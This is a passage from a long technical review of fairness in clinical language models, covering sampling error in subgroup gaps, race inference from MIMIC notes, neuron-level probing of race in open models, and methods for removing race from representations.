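The gaps against Hispanic patients and in favour of Medicare patients mostly kept their direction across seeds. For Black patients, a typical run had about four significant gaps, so one task switching direction would change the share of gaps in each direction by 25 percentage points. When only the seed changes, two standard deviations either side of the average spans about one to seven significant gaps.

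Such variation could explain why the gaps for Black patients mostly changed direction after the ethnicity debiasing in *Hurtful Words*.

Repeating the training does not account for chance in the selection of test patients, because every model was tested on the same ones. If the few Hispanic patients in the test set happened to be unusually hard to diagnose, all 100 runs would show a gap that might disappear in another group of patients.

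### Thirty patients and six hundred

The luck of which patients end up in the test set is called sampling error. A true-positive rate, another name for recall, depends only on the patients who are ill. Its 95 percent margin is roughly

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of ill patients)

With a rate of 80 percent and 30 ill patients, the margin of error is 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 94 percent. With 600 ill patients, the margin is about 3 points.

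A group with only thirty deaths is realistic for MIMIC-III. Amir and colleagues' test set for predicting death in hospital had 2,591 cases. About 13 percent of patients died, 9 percent were Black, and 3 percent each were Asian and Hispanic. If death rates were similar across groups, the test set contained about 286 deaths among white patients, 30 among Black patients and 10 in each of the other two groups. At a recall of 0.80, the margin of error would be about 5 points for white patients, 14 for Black patients and 25 for each of the other two groups, though the formula for the margin is unreliable with only ten deaths.

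The gap between two groups' rates has a wider margin of error than either rate alone. For the 30 Black and 286 white patients, that margin would be 15 points, and even an unlimited number of white patients would only reduce it to 14. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 80 and 75 percent, a study would need about 1,090 patients who died in each group. At a death rate of 13 percent, that requires about 8,400 patients per group, more than three times the whole test set.

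Training more models reduces the uncertainty due to seeds but not sampling error. Suppose that retraining changes a group's true recall with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The margins for the average recall would then be:

| | 30 ill patients | 600 ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 training run | 17 points | 10 points |
| 10 training runs | 15 points | 4 points |

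With 30 patients, nine extra runs barely help. With 600, they cut the margin by more than half.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) measured seed variation and sampling error separately in a speech recognition model. Across six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points, while the usual interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In a separate test of accents, increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread between seeds. The ethnicity test used more than 26,000 recordings, so seeds could easily matter more than sampling error there. For the smallest groups in MIMIC, sampling error is probably the larger problem.

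Small groups also make gaps look too large on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that measures such as the difference between the best and worst groups are biased upwards, because chance raises some groups' scores and lowers others'. If a model had a true recall of 0.80 in each of five groups with 30 ill patients, the measured recall of the best and worst groups would still differ by about 17 percentage points on average.

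Ordinary bootstrap intervals can indicate performance gaps between groups when none exist. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally sized groups with identical true performance and calculated intervals for the variance in performance between them. In 1,000 trials, the usual 95 percent interval never included the true value of zero. Their corrected interval, which subtracts the variation expected from sampling and from the bootstrap itself, included zero 99.7 percent of the time.

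### Choosing the fairest run

Amir and colleagues tested whether a developer could train many models with different seeds and keep one that is both accurate and fair. Selecting for high overall performance and small gaps together gave no statistically significant improvement, although they found no conflict between overall and subgroup performance that would rule out such a model.

The small validation set may explain why. They set aside a fifth of the training data for choosing models, which for the death task would include only about 27 Black patients who died. When many models are compared on so few patients, the smallest gap is probably partly due to chance, and that part won't carry over to the test set. Selection could work better with a larger validation group, provided the models really differ.

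A developer who tries several seeds on the test set and publishes only the fairest result can mislead readers. Ganesh and colleagues showed that developers could largely control the measured fairness gap by choosing the data order for just one pass through the training data, with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Corrupted notes and newer models

Generative models can make predictions without fine-tuning, which removes the variation caused by training seeds, but their results for small groups still change when the notes change. In *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, Koo (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both now several generations old, on 8,000 patients from MIMIC-IV. The models read discharge summaries from up to five visits and predicted which of 46 diagnosis categories would appear at the next visit. Patients had about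 nine diagnoses on average, and Koo measured the share of these that appeared in the model's top ten guesses.

Koo then corrupted the notes in four ways, one at a time. Two imitated careless record-keeping, by deleting laboratory values (at a rate of 20 to 30 percent) or pasting an earlier note into the current one (30 to 40 percent). The other two imitated transcription errors, such as "pane" for "pain", and scanning errors, such as "h1story" for "history" (5 to 15 percent each).

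Overall recall hardly moved. Gemini scored 47.9 percent on the original notes and between 47.8 and 48.1 percent on the corrupted ones. GPT-4o mini scored 36.3 percent and then between 36.1 and 36.4. Gemini's results by recorded race varied more. The margins below come from Koo's published interval widths, and the last column shows what they would be if the white patients' margin changed only with group size:

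| Group | Patients | Recall, original notes | Largest change after corruption | 95% margin | Margin expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | 47.0% | +0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Black | 1,153 | 50.4% | −0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Hispanic | 381 | 51.7% | +0.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Other | 263 | 48.2% | +1.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Asian | 240 | 50.9% | +1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Unknown | 221 | 47.6% | +0.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

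Group size alone predicts nearly all of the difference in margins, as the last two columns show. This casts doubt on Koo's conclusion that the models are less dependable for minority patients and that small group size does not explain this. The changes also look like noise. For five of the six groups, Gemini's largest change was an improvement, which is hard to explain as an effect of damaged notes. Sound-alike errors raised recall for the "Other" group by 1.0 point in Gemini but lowered it by 0.7 points in GPT-4o mini.

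Each model read the original and corrupted notes of the same patients, so much of the sampling error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The margins of error are therefore not quite the right test of the changes. Resampling the patients and recalculating the change each time would give a suitable interval and might reveal a small real effect.

A rerun on the original notes would be useful too. Koo set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, found that a model run on a vendor's servers still gave inconsistent answers at that setting. At default settings, their main model's clinical decision changed in 8.7 percent of paired reruns of an unchanged case.

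One racial difference in Koo's data is larger than sampling error. Recall was higher for Black than for white patients by about 3 points in Gemini and 2 in GPT-4o mini, with a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points, and the difference persisted under every type of corruption. Gemini's precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was almost the same for both groups, so Black patients probably had slightly fewer recorded diagnoses. Ten guesses can cover a shorter list more easily, so the higher recall may not mean that the models understood Black patients' notes better.

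### Reporting a gap

Some studies draw conclusions about fairness from groups far too small to support them. *Eigen-guided transformer*, a paper on forecasting kidney disease, describes its model's accuracy as generally equitable across groups in MIMIC-IV. The test set included ten Asian patients, and the paper reports the lowest error of any ethnic group for them, without a confidence interval.

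An interval helps only if readers consider its width. *P-WIN deployment* tested a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model caught 83 percent of events among white children and 57 percent among Black children. The paper describes the model as fair because this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But the interval for Black children ran from 33 to 81 percent, so the data are compatible with a very large gap or almost none.

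A sound report on MIMIC would give the number of ill patients in each group, because that number limits what anyone can learn about recall. It would train the model with several seeds and publish the spread, not only the best run or the average. The number of seeds needed depends on the measure, with Ginjala and colleagues' estimates ranging from one to 94. The report would also estimate sampling error by resampling whole patients rather than individual notes, since notes about the same person are not independent.

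The researchers should also choose their groups and measures before looking at the results. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, did this for 158 subgroups, using vital signs, test results and other structured data from MIMIC-IV and a database covering 208 hospitals. The method corrects for the number of statistical tests and scores subgroups by how much two models differ in AUC, giving more weight to those with high death rates. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but there were too few for a firm conclusion. Only the broader group of all heart patients had both a statistically distinguishable result and enough patients to support it.

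## Direct and indirect mentions of race in clinical text

Researchers need to know each patient's race to measure gaps between racial groups, but hospital records often leave it blank. Some researchers therefore build models that identify race from clinical notes. A note may state the patient's race directly or contain only indirect clues, such as a mention of an interpreter or a country of birth.

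### The case for and against inferring race

UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care* describes a 2026 study in which Abulibdeh and colleagues, at a Toronto hospital network and elsewhere, compared how well several language models predicted race from clinicians' notes. The most accurate and fairest model was built to follow the layered structure of the notes, while the others read them as one continuous text. *Building Fairer AI* also links many of the gaps in accuracy between patient groups to how clinicians had written the notes.

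*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay about the study, argues that researchers who ignore race leave disparities unmeasured, so nobody can hold hospitals accountable for them. It concedes that using algorithms to infer race risks reinforcing categories that medicine has long misapplied.

Another objection is that inferred race can give wrong measurements. Suppose doctors miss an illness in 20 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of white patients, and a program puts one in five patients of each race in the wrong group. With equal numbers of Black and white patients, the measured rates are 18 and 12 percent, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If only one patient in ten is Black, roughly as in MIMIC-III, the measured gap is less than 3 points, because most of the patients labelled Black are white.

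Those errors are random, but systematic errors can instead exaggerate a gap. If a program identifies Black patients partly by the word "dialysis", too many of the patients it labels Black will have kidney disease, and a study using its labels will overstate the racial difference in kidney disease.

A program could avoid guessing by extracting race only where a clinician wrote it down, but it would miss most patients, and it would miss some groups more than others. In UCSF's intensive care units, clinicians mentioned race more than twice as often for Black patients as for white patients, so Black patients would make up 19 percent of the patients the program found, compared with 9 percent of all patients.

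Researchers can correct for these errors in group statistics if they have self-reported race for a sample of patients and can estimate how often the program is wrong. Using the program's guess to fill in an individual's record is harder to defend, since the patient may have chosen not to answer. Hospitals could also collect better data on race. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, treat the quality of these records as a question of equity in medical AI.

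### How C-REACT separates direct from indirect mentions

Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues (2024) published *C-REACT*, a set of 17,281 annotated sentences for training and testing models that identify race. They searched 59,652 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III for words such as "male" and headings such as "Social History", and found 794,841 sentences that might discuss a patient's race or ethnicity. They sampled the final set from these, giving priority to sentences with keywords such as "Black", "AA" or "Spanish".

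Four people without clinical training marked every phrase that could describe a patient's race or ethnicity. They used four categories:

| Type of mention | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Race | "Pt is 42 yo AA female" |
| Direct | Ethnicity | "Pt is 23 yo Latino" |
| Indirect | Country or ancestry | "Pt is a 23 yo Korean female" |
| Indirect | Language | "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" |

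About 4,840 sentences, or 28 percent, contain at least one marked phrase. The share in ordinary notes must be much lower, because the sampling favoured such sentences.

Ten clinicians separately read the same 5,834 sentences, which included nearly every sentence with a marked phrase. They assigned each sentence a race and an ethnicity from the US federal categories, or chose "No Information Indicated", and the majority decided the label. For each category with at least 300 sentences, every clinician's kappa against the majority of the other nine was above 0.6, and half scored above 0.8. The physicians who read redacted notes for Adam and colleagues had barely agreed with one another, so a few explicit words make a great difference to human readers.

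Clinicians can agree on a label that is wrong. Ten of them may all label a patient who "recently immigrated from France" as white when the patient is Black. C-REACT's labels are clinicians' inferences from one sentence, not recorded race, and the note itself may reflect only the writer's impression. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues caution that self-reported race is more faithful to a patient's identity.

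The clinicians received the other 11,447 sentences with no phrases marked, and only one clinician read each. They assigned a race to some sentences that discussed food, occupation, immigration status or wars. The team does not regard these topics as evidence of race but left the labels in for other researchers to judge. A model trained on the whole set could therefore learn to guess race from a patient's diet or job.

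Researchers disagree about which mentions of race count as direct. C-REACT counts "Korean" as indirect because it names a country. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) counts geographic origin as an explicit mention of race, so it would treat "Korean" as direct. *PAINT* (2026), a project on descriptions of pain, instructs its model to extract race only when the text states it and never to infer it from names or locations, which leaves it unclear whether "Korean" would count. Because of these differences, two studies could report quite different rates of "explicit" racial mentions in the same notes.

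Direct words can mislead too. "AA" can mean African American or Alcoholics Anonymous. *AskDoc* (2025), a study of medical questions that patients post online, gives the example of a Black patient describing a "white discharge" from a lump. Its program therefore searches for racial words only near the patient's stated gender. This rule finds "white" in "45 yo white male" but misses race mentioned elsewhere.

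### Checking which words a race classifier uses

Members of the C-REACT team also audited models trained to identify race and ethnicity in clinical text. They compared the words that most influenced a model's prediction with the phrases people had marked as related to race or ethnicity. Greater overlap means the model relies more on what a human reader would accept as evidence.

In the invented sentence "68 yo Haitian woman on dialysis", an annotator would mark "Haitian" as indicating race. The classifier agrees with the annotator if "Haitian" also influences its answer most. If "dialysis" influences it most, the classifier may still answer "Black" and be counted as correct, but it will probably give the same answer for a white patient on dialysis.

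The audited models appeared to perform well but had learned associations that the team found concerning and that could cause harm if developers don't address them. Ordinary accuracy tests are bad at detecting these associations. If an illness is more common among Black patients at one hospital, a classifier that uses that correlation as a shortcut will also do well on test patients from that hospital. Its accuracy might drop only at a hospital with different patients.

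A mismatch isn't always a fault, though. The C-REACT annotators marked only four kinds of phrase, so a classifier that relied on "kosher" would not match their annotations, even though the word carries some information about race. Someone has to read the mismatched words to decide which associations are harmful.

### Finding a direction for each race

Hu and colleagues used C-REACT to look for individual neurons connected with race in three general-purpose models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B from the United States, Mistral-7B from France and Qwen2.5-7B from China. They wanted to test whether changing those neurons would change the models' answers.

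They started with a linear probe. As these models process text, they keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The team took these numbers at the final layer and averaged them over all the tokens in a sentence to get a single list, h. For each racial group c, the probe has a list of weights of the same length, w(c), and a constant, b(c). It computes

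score(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The probe then converts the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training adjusts the weights until the labelled group usually gets the highest score. The weights w(c) can then serve as a direction for that group, because moving h along w(c) raises the group's score.

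For each model, the team trained one probe on direct mentions of race and another on indirect mentions. Each probe predicted white, Black or Asian. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each group, then averages those scores with equal weight regardless of group size.

| Model | Direct: accuracy | Direct: macro-F1 | Indirect: accuracy | Indirect: macro-F1 |
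|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 90.4% | 0.79 | 81.6% | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 90.7% | 0.70 | 75.9% | 0.74 |
| Llama | 94.0% | 0.85 | 80.5% | 0.80 |

Mistral's direct probe is about as accurate as Qwen's but has a lower macro-F1, so it must do worse on at least one of the smaller groups.

The published accuracies are consistent with test sets of 332 sentences that mention race directly and 87 that mention it indirectly, or multiples of these numbers. If there were only 87 indirect sentences, Qwen's probe classified one more of them correctly than Llama's and five more than Mistral's, differences too small to rank the models.

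### Reading the directions as words

To interpret the directions, Hu and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally ends by turning its final representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens feeds something else into that last step, in this case the direction w(c), and lists the tokens with the highest scores. These are some of the recognisable words among the top 20:

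| Group | Model | From direct mentions | From indirect mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Qwen | "white" (in Chinese) | Russian, Russia |
| White | Mistral | none | Moscow, Russian, Polish |
| White | Llama | none | Russia, Kremlin, Putin |
| Black | Qwen | African, Africa | Haiti, tropical |
| Black | Mistral | African, blacks, slavery | Caribbean, Cuba, Nigeria |
| Black | Llama | black, African, Afro | Haiti, Caribbean, Bahamas |
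| Asian | Qwen | Asian, Asia | Chinese, Tibetan |
| Asian | Mistral | Asian, Taiwan, Japanese | Korea, Vietnam |
| Asian | Llama | Asian, Indonesian | Cambodia, Chinese, Buddhism |

The direct probes mostly point to names of racial groups, and the indirect probes to countries and languages. The full lists are much messier than the table. For example, the first token in Qwen's indirect list for white patients is "RaisePropertyChanged", a piece of computer code.

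Mistral's and Llama's direct lists for white patients contain no recognisable racial word, although the probes are accurate. A probe with only three options can identify a white patient by finding no evidence for the other two groups, so its "white" direction need not correspond to any word. A second experiment, with probes trained on a set of machine-written statements about minority groups called ToxiGen, had the same result. Qwen's probe was right 75 percent of the time, but its top 20 tokens for Black people were code fragments and unrelated words.

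### What the directions owe to Boston

"Russian" dominates the indirect lists because it is the most common language mentioned for white patients in C-REACT. Clinicians have little reason to record that a patient speaks English. The indirect probe therefore learns to predict "white" from what distinguishes white immigrants at one Boston hospital, although most white Americans have no connection with Russia. "Russian" also pointed to white patients in the nursing notes that Adam and colleagues studied.

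Haitian and Caribbean words are probably associated with Black patients for a similar reason, since Boston has a large Haitian community. A probe trained the same way at a hospital in Minneapolis, where many Black immigrants come from Somalia, would probably pick out different countries. A developer who used the Boston direction there to detect or remove information about race could miss many Somali patients.

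The three models processed the same Boston sentences, but some of the words in their lists differ. Haiti appears in the lists for Qwen and Llama, while Mistral's list has Cuba, Nigeria and Brazil. Differences in the models' earlier training may explain this, but the cause could also be chance, because the team reports one probe per model and type of mention. Retraining each probe on random resamples of the sentences would show how much its list varies for the same model.

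Some of the associations in the lists come from the model's own training rather than the hospital's notes. One Llama neuron, whose top words include Mississippi, Jamaica and Caribbean, appeared in both the ToxiGen and the C-REACT experiments, so Llama must have grouped those words before it was shown either set of sentences. The hospital's sentences determine which of a model's existing associations a probe picks out.

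### From directions to neurons

A neuron, in this experiment, is a small unit inside one of the model's layers. It has a fixed output vector, v, and an activation, a, which depends on the text. A block of neurons adds to the residual stream

a(1) × v(1) + a(2) × v(2) + …

If a neuron's output vector points in nearly the same direction as w(Asian), a positive activation pushes the representation towards "Asian" and a negative one pushes it away. Hu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each group's direction and every neuron in the last four layers, and took the 20 most similar neurons. They then applied the logit lens to these neurons and kept only those whose top words clearly matched the group.

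This last step limits what the neurons' words can prove, because the team selected neurons that had racial words. The selection was also fairly loose. One of Qwen's "Asian" neurons has mostly words meaning "habit", probably because the Chinese character for "habit" is also the surname of Xi Jinping, whose name is among the neuron's words too. No neuron made the final list for indirect mentions of Asian patients in Mistral.

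Some of the associations are harmful. A Qwen neuron linked to direct mentions of Black patients has "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation" among its top words, and another has "slave" and "slavery". These words may come from texts that condemn racism as easily as from racist texts. They show that the model connects the topics, but only a test of its output can show whether the connection affects patients.

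### Asking the models to name a patient's race

For that test, the team showed the models sentences with only indirect cues and asked them to choose one of three races. The three models made very different errors:

| Error | Qwen | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient labelled Asian | 27 | 4 | 395 |
| White patient labelled Black | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| All other errors | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Total | 36 | 21 | 413 |

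When asked, Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients (74 percent) as Asian. Yet the probe trained on Llama's representations correctly classified about 80 percent of indirect mentions. The representations contained the information needed for a better answer, but Llama did not use it.

The prompt may have contributed to Llama's errors. It listed the options in the order white, Black, Asian, and language models sometimes favour an option because of its position. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would show whether Llama was choosing "Asian" or the last option. The prompt also left out "No Information Indicated", which C-REACT's clinicians could choose and which is a reasonable answer for a sentence that says only that a patient speaks Russian.

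Hu and colleagues then measured how active the selected neurons were during these answers. They found that the groups of neurons with consistently high activation often matched a model's most common error, and suggested that those neurons may help to cause it. The average activations are less convincing when broken down by the outcome of each answer:

| Neurons | White patient, correct answer | White patient, model's usual error | Patient of the neurons' own group, correct answer |
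|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Asian (direct) | 6.04 | 5.85 | 3.86 |
| Mistral, Black (direct) | 0.82 | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| Llama, Asian (direct) | −0.53 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
| Llama, Asian (indirect) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Qwen's "Asian" neurons were least active for patients whose true label was Asian. Among white patients, they were slightly more active when Qwen labelled the patient correctly than when it mislabelled the patient as Asian. These neurons might still make Qwen more likely to answer "Asian" for every patient, but their activity doesn't explain why it mislabelled some white patients and not others. Mistral's "Black" neurons were more active for white patients than for Black ones. Only Llama's indirect neurons showed the expected pattern, and the differences were small.

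### Flipping the neurons

The last step was an intervention. While a model was answering, the team forced the selected neurons to push away from the wrong label. They multiplied each positive activation by −5 and each negative one by 5, so the result was always negative:

new activation = −5 × |old activation|

An activation of 2 becomes −10, and an activation of −1 becomes −5. The team also tried factors of 10 and 20.

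They applied this to each model's most common error. At a factor of 5, flipping the neurons found through direct mentions corrected all of Qwen's errors, 75 percent of Mistral's and about 80 percent of Llama's. Mistral's figure represents 12 of 16 white patients mislabelled as Black, so each patient counts for about six percentage points. The original wrong label disappeared in all three models, and the remaining wrong answers named another race or were not valid options.

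Flipping the neurons found through indirect mentions worked less well and left some of the original wrong labels in place. Hu and colleagues suggest that many parts of a model respond to cues such as language and country, so other parts can compensate when a few neurons change. The neurons found through direct mentions are closer to the words the model has to produce. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully control this kind of bias by changing a small set of neurons.

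Larger factors often made the results worse. At a factor of 20, 63 percent of Qwen's answers were invalid, and Mistral increasingly labelled white patients Asian. The invalid answers the team published include "Russian" and "Yellow", an old and offensive term for Asian people. A model that answers "Yellow" no longer produces the label "Asian" but still has the association behind it.

The experiment shows that these neurons can change a model's answer. It is weaker evidence that they caused the errors, because a strong enough push away from "Asian" should reduce the number of "Asian" answers whatever caused them. In Llama, for example, the direct "Asian" neurons already had a negative average activation when the model mislabelled white patients, so on average they were pushing against the error before the team changed them. Multiplying their activations by 5 mostly strengthened that push.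 Setting the activations to zero, or replacing them with those from another sentence, would better test what the neurons normally contribute.

Correcting errors on white patients may also create errors on others. A model that never answered "Asian" would never mislabel a white patient as Asian, but it would get every Asian patient wrong. The reported correction rates cover only sentences the models had mislabelled, so they do not measure how many correct answers the flip would make wrong. The team also did not test whether the same neurons affect predictions about diagnosis or treatment, which matter more to patients than a model's guess about their race.

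### The patients left out

C-REACT draws on 12,000 patients, but Hu and colleagues found only three labelled Native American or Alaska Native and none labelled Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three patients are too few to train or test a probe, so the clinical experiment left both groups out. In the ToxiGen experiment, which did include Native Americans, all three models had neurons for that group with words such as "colonial" among their top tokens. No one knows whether those neurons respond to clinical notes about Native American patients.

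Latino patients are missing for a different reason. C-REACT follows the federal categories and records Latino as an ethnicity, separately from race, while Hu and colleagues' clinical probes used only race. C-REACT gives "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" as an example of an indirect mention, but "Latino" was not a possible output of the probes or the models.

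## Attempts to remove race from representations or even out errors

Hu and colleagues changed a few neurons in models that were already trained. Developers can also try to remove race from a model's whole representation of a note, or leave it there and train the model to make errors equally often in each racial group.

### An attempt to separate race from illness

*On the Difficulty of Disentangling Race in Representations of Clinical Notes*, a short paper on MIMIC-III, tested three ways of disentangling race, that is, confining it to one part of the representation. The researchers wanted clinicians to be able to choose whether a prediction used race and to see how much that choice changed the prediction. They did not want to destroy the information, because some predictions should take a patient's demographics into account.

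They applied each method to three versions of BERT: ClinicalBERT, PubMedBERT (trained on biomedical research) and a model trained from scratch on the MIMIC-III notes. The models predicted eight conditions from physicians' and nurses' notes, each affecting at least 20 percent of patients. The researchers included only Black and white patients because results for smaller groups would be too noisy. They averaged the AUC over the eight conditions and five random seeds per condition.

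They then probed for race with a small neural network that received only the part of the representation that should have been free of race. They used 800 patients for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing.

### Gradient reversal

Training a neural network moves each of its numbers in whichever direction lowers the model's error. It finds that direction from the gradient, the rate at which the error would change if the number rose slightly. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a layer that reverses a classifier's gradient, as the adversarial debiasing in *Hurtful Words* did for gender. To remove race, the developer puts this layer between the representation and a classifier that predicts race. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the classifier by a negative number, −λ.

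Suppose that raising one number in the representation helps the model both fill in blanks and predict race, with loss gradients of −0.3 and −0.2. If λ is 0.5, the reversed race gradient is +0.1 and the total is −0.2, so training still raises the number. If λ is 2, the reversed gradient is +0.4 and the total is +0.1, so training lowers the number and the model gets worse at filling in blanks.

In the hospital experiment, the researchers added the patient's race to the end of each note as an extra token and continued training the model to fill in blanks. One classifier predicted race using that token and another predicted it without the token, and the researchers reversed the gradient only for the second. If the method had worked, the extra token would have held the information about race, and a clinician could then have included the token or left it out.

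The classifier used in training can miss remaining information, as *Hurtful Words* found with gender, so a separate probe is necessary. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while an adversary was trained to distinguish African-American English from Standard American English, using dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49 percent, no better than guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. One likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing, while the new classifier learns from a fixed one.

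### Masking with patient triplets

Masking switches off parts of a trained model and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) looked for two sets of connections in BERT, one for each kind of information they wanted to separate. For each set, they scored every connection in the last six layers and switched off those below a cut-off. Training adjusted the scores but not BERT's own weights, and a penalty discouraged overlap between the sets.

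For hospital notes, the researchers trained the masks on triplets of patients. Patients A and P have the same diagnosis but different recorded races, while A and N have the same race but different diagnoses. In the illness representation, A should be closer to P than to N, so the loss for each triplet is

max(0, distance(A, P) − distance(A, N) + 2)

where 2 is the margin that Zhang and colleagues used. If the two distances are 3 and 4, the loss is 1. If training changes them to 2 and 5, the sum is −1, so the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect. In the race representation, P and N swap places.

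### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (2016) describes a version in which one network, the encoder, turns the input into a bell curve for each of several hidden numbers. The program draws a value from each curve, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the input from those values. The loss penalises poor reconstructions and curves that differ from a fixed standard curve. The second penalty limits how much the hidden numbers can store. To disentangle race, developers reserve some of the hidden numbers for it and train the others to hold everything else.

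### What happened to race and to the predictions

All three versions of BERT showed the same pattern. Masking did not isolate any part of the model that captured clinical content without also predicting race. Gradient reversal and the autoencoder made race somewhat harder to predict, but the models became significantly worse at predicting illness. The researchers concluded that these two methods failed to separate race from illness and also destroyed clinically useful features.

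The race results are less precise than the illness results because the probe's test set had only 100 patients. If about 10 of them were Black, as in MIMIC-III overall, an AUC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.17. With 50 Black patients, the margin would be about 0.09. In any one model, a moderate fall in the probe's score could therefore be due to chance. Three models showed the same pattern, which is some reassurance, but all were trained and tested on patients from one hospital.

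Masking had worked much better on tweets. Zhang and colleagues trained models to recognise toxic tweets and then probed for the author's self-reported race, where 50 is guessing:

| Method | Toxicity score | Race probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.4 | 93.0 |
| Gradient reversal | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Variational autoencoder with BERT | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Masked weights | 70.4 | 59.8 |

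The tweet experiment was easier in two ways. Black users had written 85 percent of the toxic tweets in the training set, but toxicity and race were unrelated in the test set, so a model could ignore race without losing accuracy on the test. The researchers also trained and tested the probe on tweets in which the two were unrelated, so the probe could not infer race from toxicity. The hospital paper describes no such balancing, so its probe could have used illness as a clue to race.

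The autoencoder's poor performance may have little to do with medicine. Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder scored 67.5 at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, compared with 87.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. A method that does so much worse on movie reviews would probably also do considerably worse on hospital notes, whatever the relationship between race and illness.

### Why full removal costs accuracy

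The hospital researchers found their result "somewhat unsurprising" in retrospect. Clinical concepts in the notes correlate with race, so a model must either represent those concepts, which reveals something about race, or omit them and predict illness less well.

Suppose a condition affects 40 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, and a representation records only whether a patient has it. Draw one patient from each group and guess that the one with the condition belongs to group A. The patient from A has it and the patient from B does not in 0.40 × 0.90 = 36 percent of pairs. The two patients have the same status in 58 percent of pairs, and guessing is right in half of those. The AUC for predicting the group is therefore 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula:

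AUC = 0.5 + (difference between the two groups' rates) ÷ 2

To hide patients' race completely, a developer has to make every representation equally common in both racial groups. Suppose each group has 100 patients, with 40 ill in group A and 10 ill in group B. If each patient in A is paired with a patient in B who has the same representation, at most 10 of the ill patients in A can be paired with ill patients, and the other 30 must be paired with healthy ones. A classifier has to make the same prediction for both patients in a pair, so it makes at least 30 errors, however good the model is.

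*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if any method makes predictions independent of group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the outcome is between them. Here the sum is at least 30 percent, so at least one group has an error rate of 15 percent or more.

How much a useful representation has to reveal about race depends on how different the groups are. If a condition affects 27 percent of one group and 22 percent of the other, knowing who has it predicts race with an AUC of only 0.525. Several conditions together reveal more. Two conditions that each affect 40 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, and occur independently within each group, give an AUC of 0.74. A model also needs symptoms and test results to recognise an illness, and these may be related to race too.

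Perfect removal also limits how much information of any kind a representation can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that it can keep at most the information in the original that knowing the patient's group would not reveal. That could be most of the information in a note, but it may not include what a model needs to predict illness. The proof assumes that no original representation occurs in more than one group, which would rarely hold for patients with similar illnesses.

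### Removing race within each diagnosis

Developers can still remove racial signals that are irrelevant to the task. A model that predicts kidney failure does not need information about whether a patient speaks Russian or keeps kosher. Adam and colleagues' classifier predicted race almost as well among patients who shared an illness, such as diabetes, as among patients in general.

A more suitable aim is to make race unrecoverable among patients with the same outcome. In the example, all ill patients would share one representation and all healthy patients another. Group A would still have more ill patients, but the representation would not distinguish an ill patient in A from one in B. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) showed that predictions from such a representation satisfy equalized odds and that the minimum of 0.30 no longer applies. The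 paper's method trains one adversary on people with the outcome and another on people without it.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two aims in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* The three datasets below contain census or crime records, not clinical notes. Some comparisons are by race or racial composition, and others are by sex. A larger equalized-odds gap means more unequal errors.

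| Dataset and measure | No removal | Full removal | Removal within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: AUC | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Adult: equalized-odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch: AUC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dutch: equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
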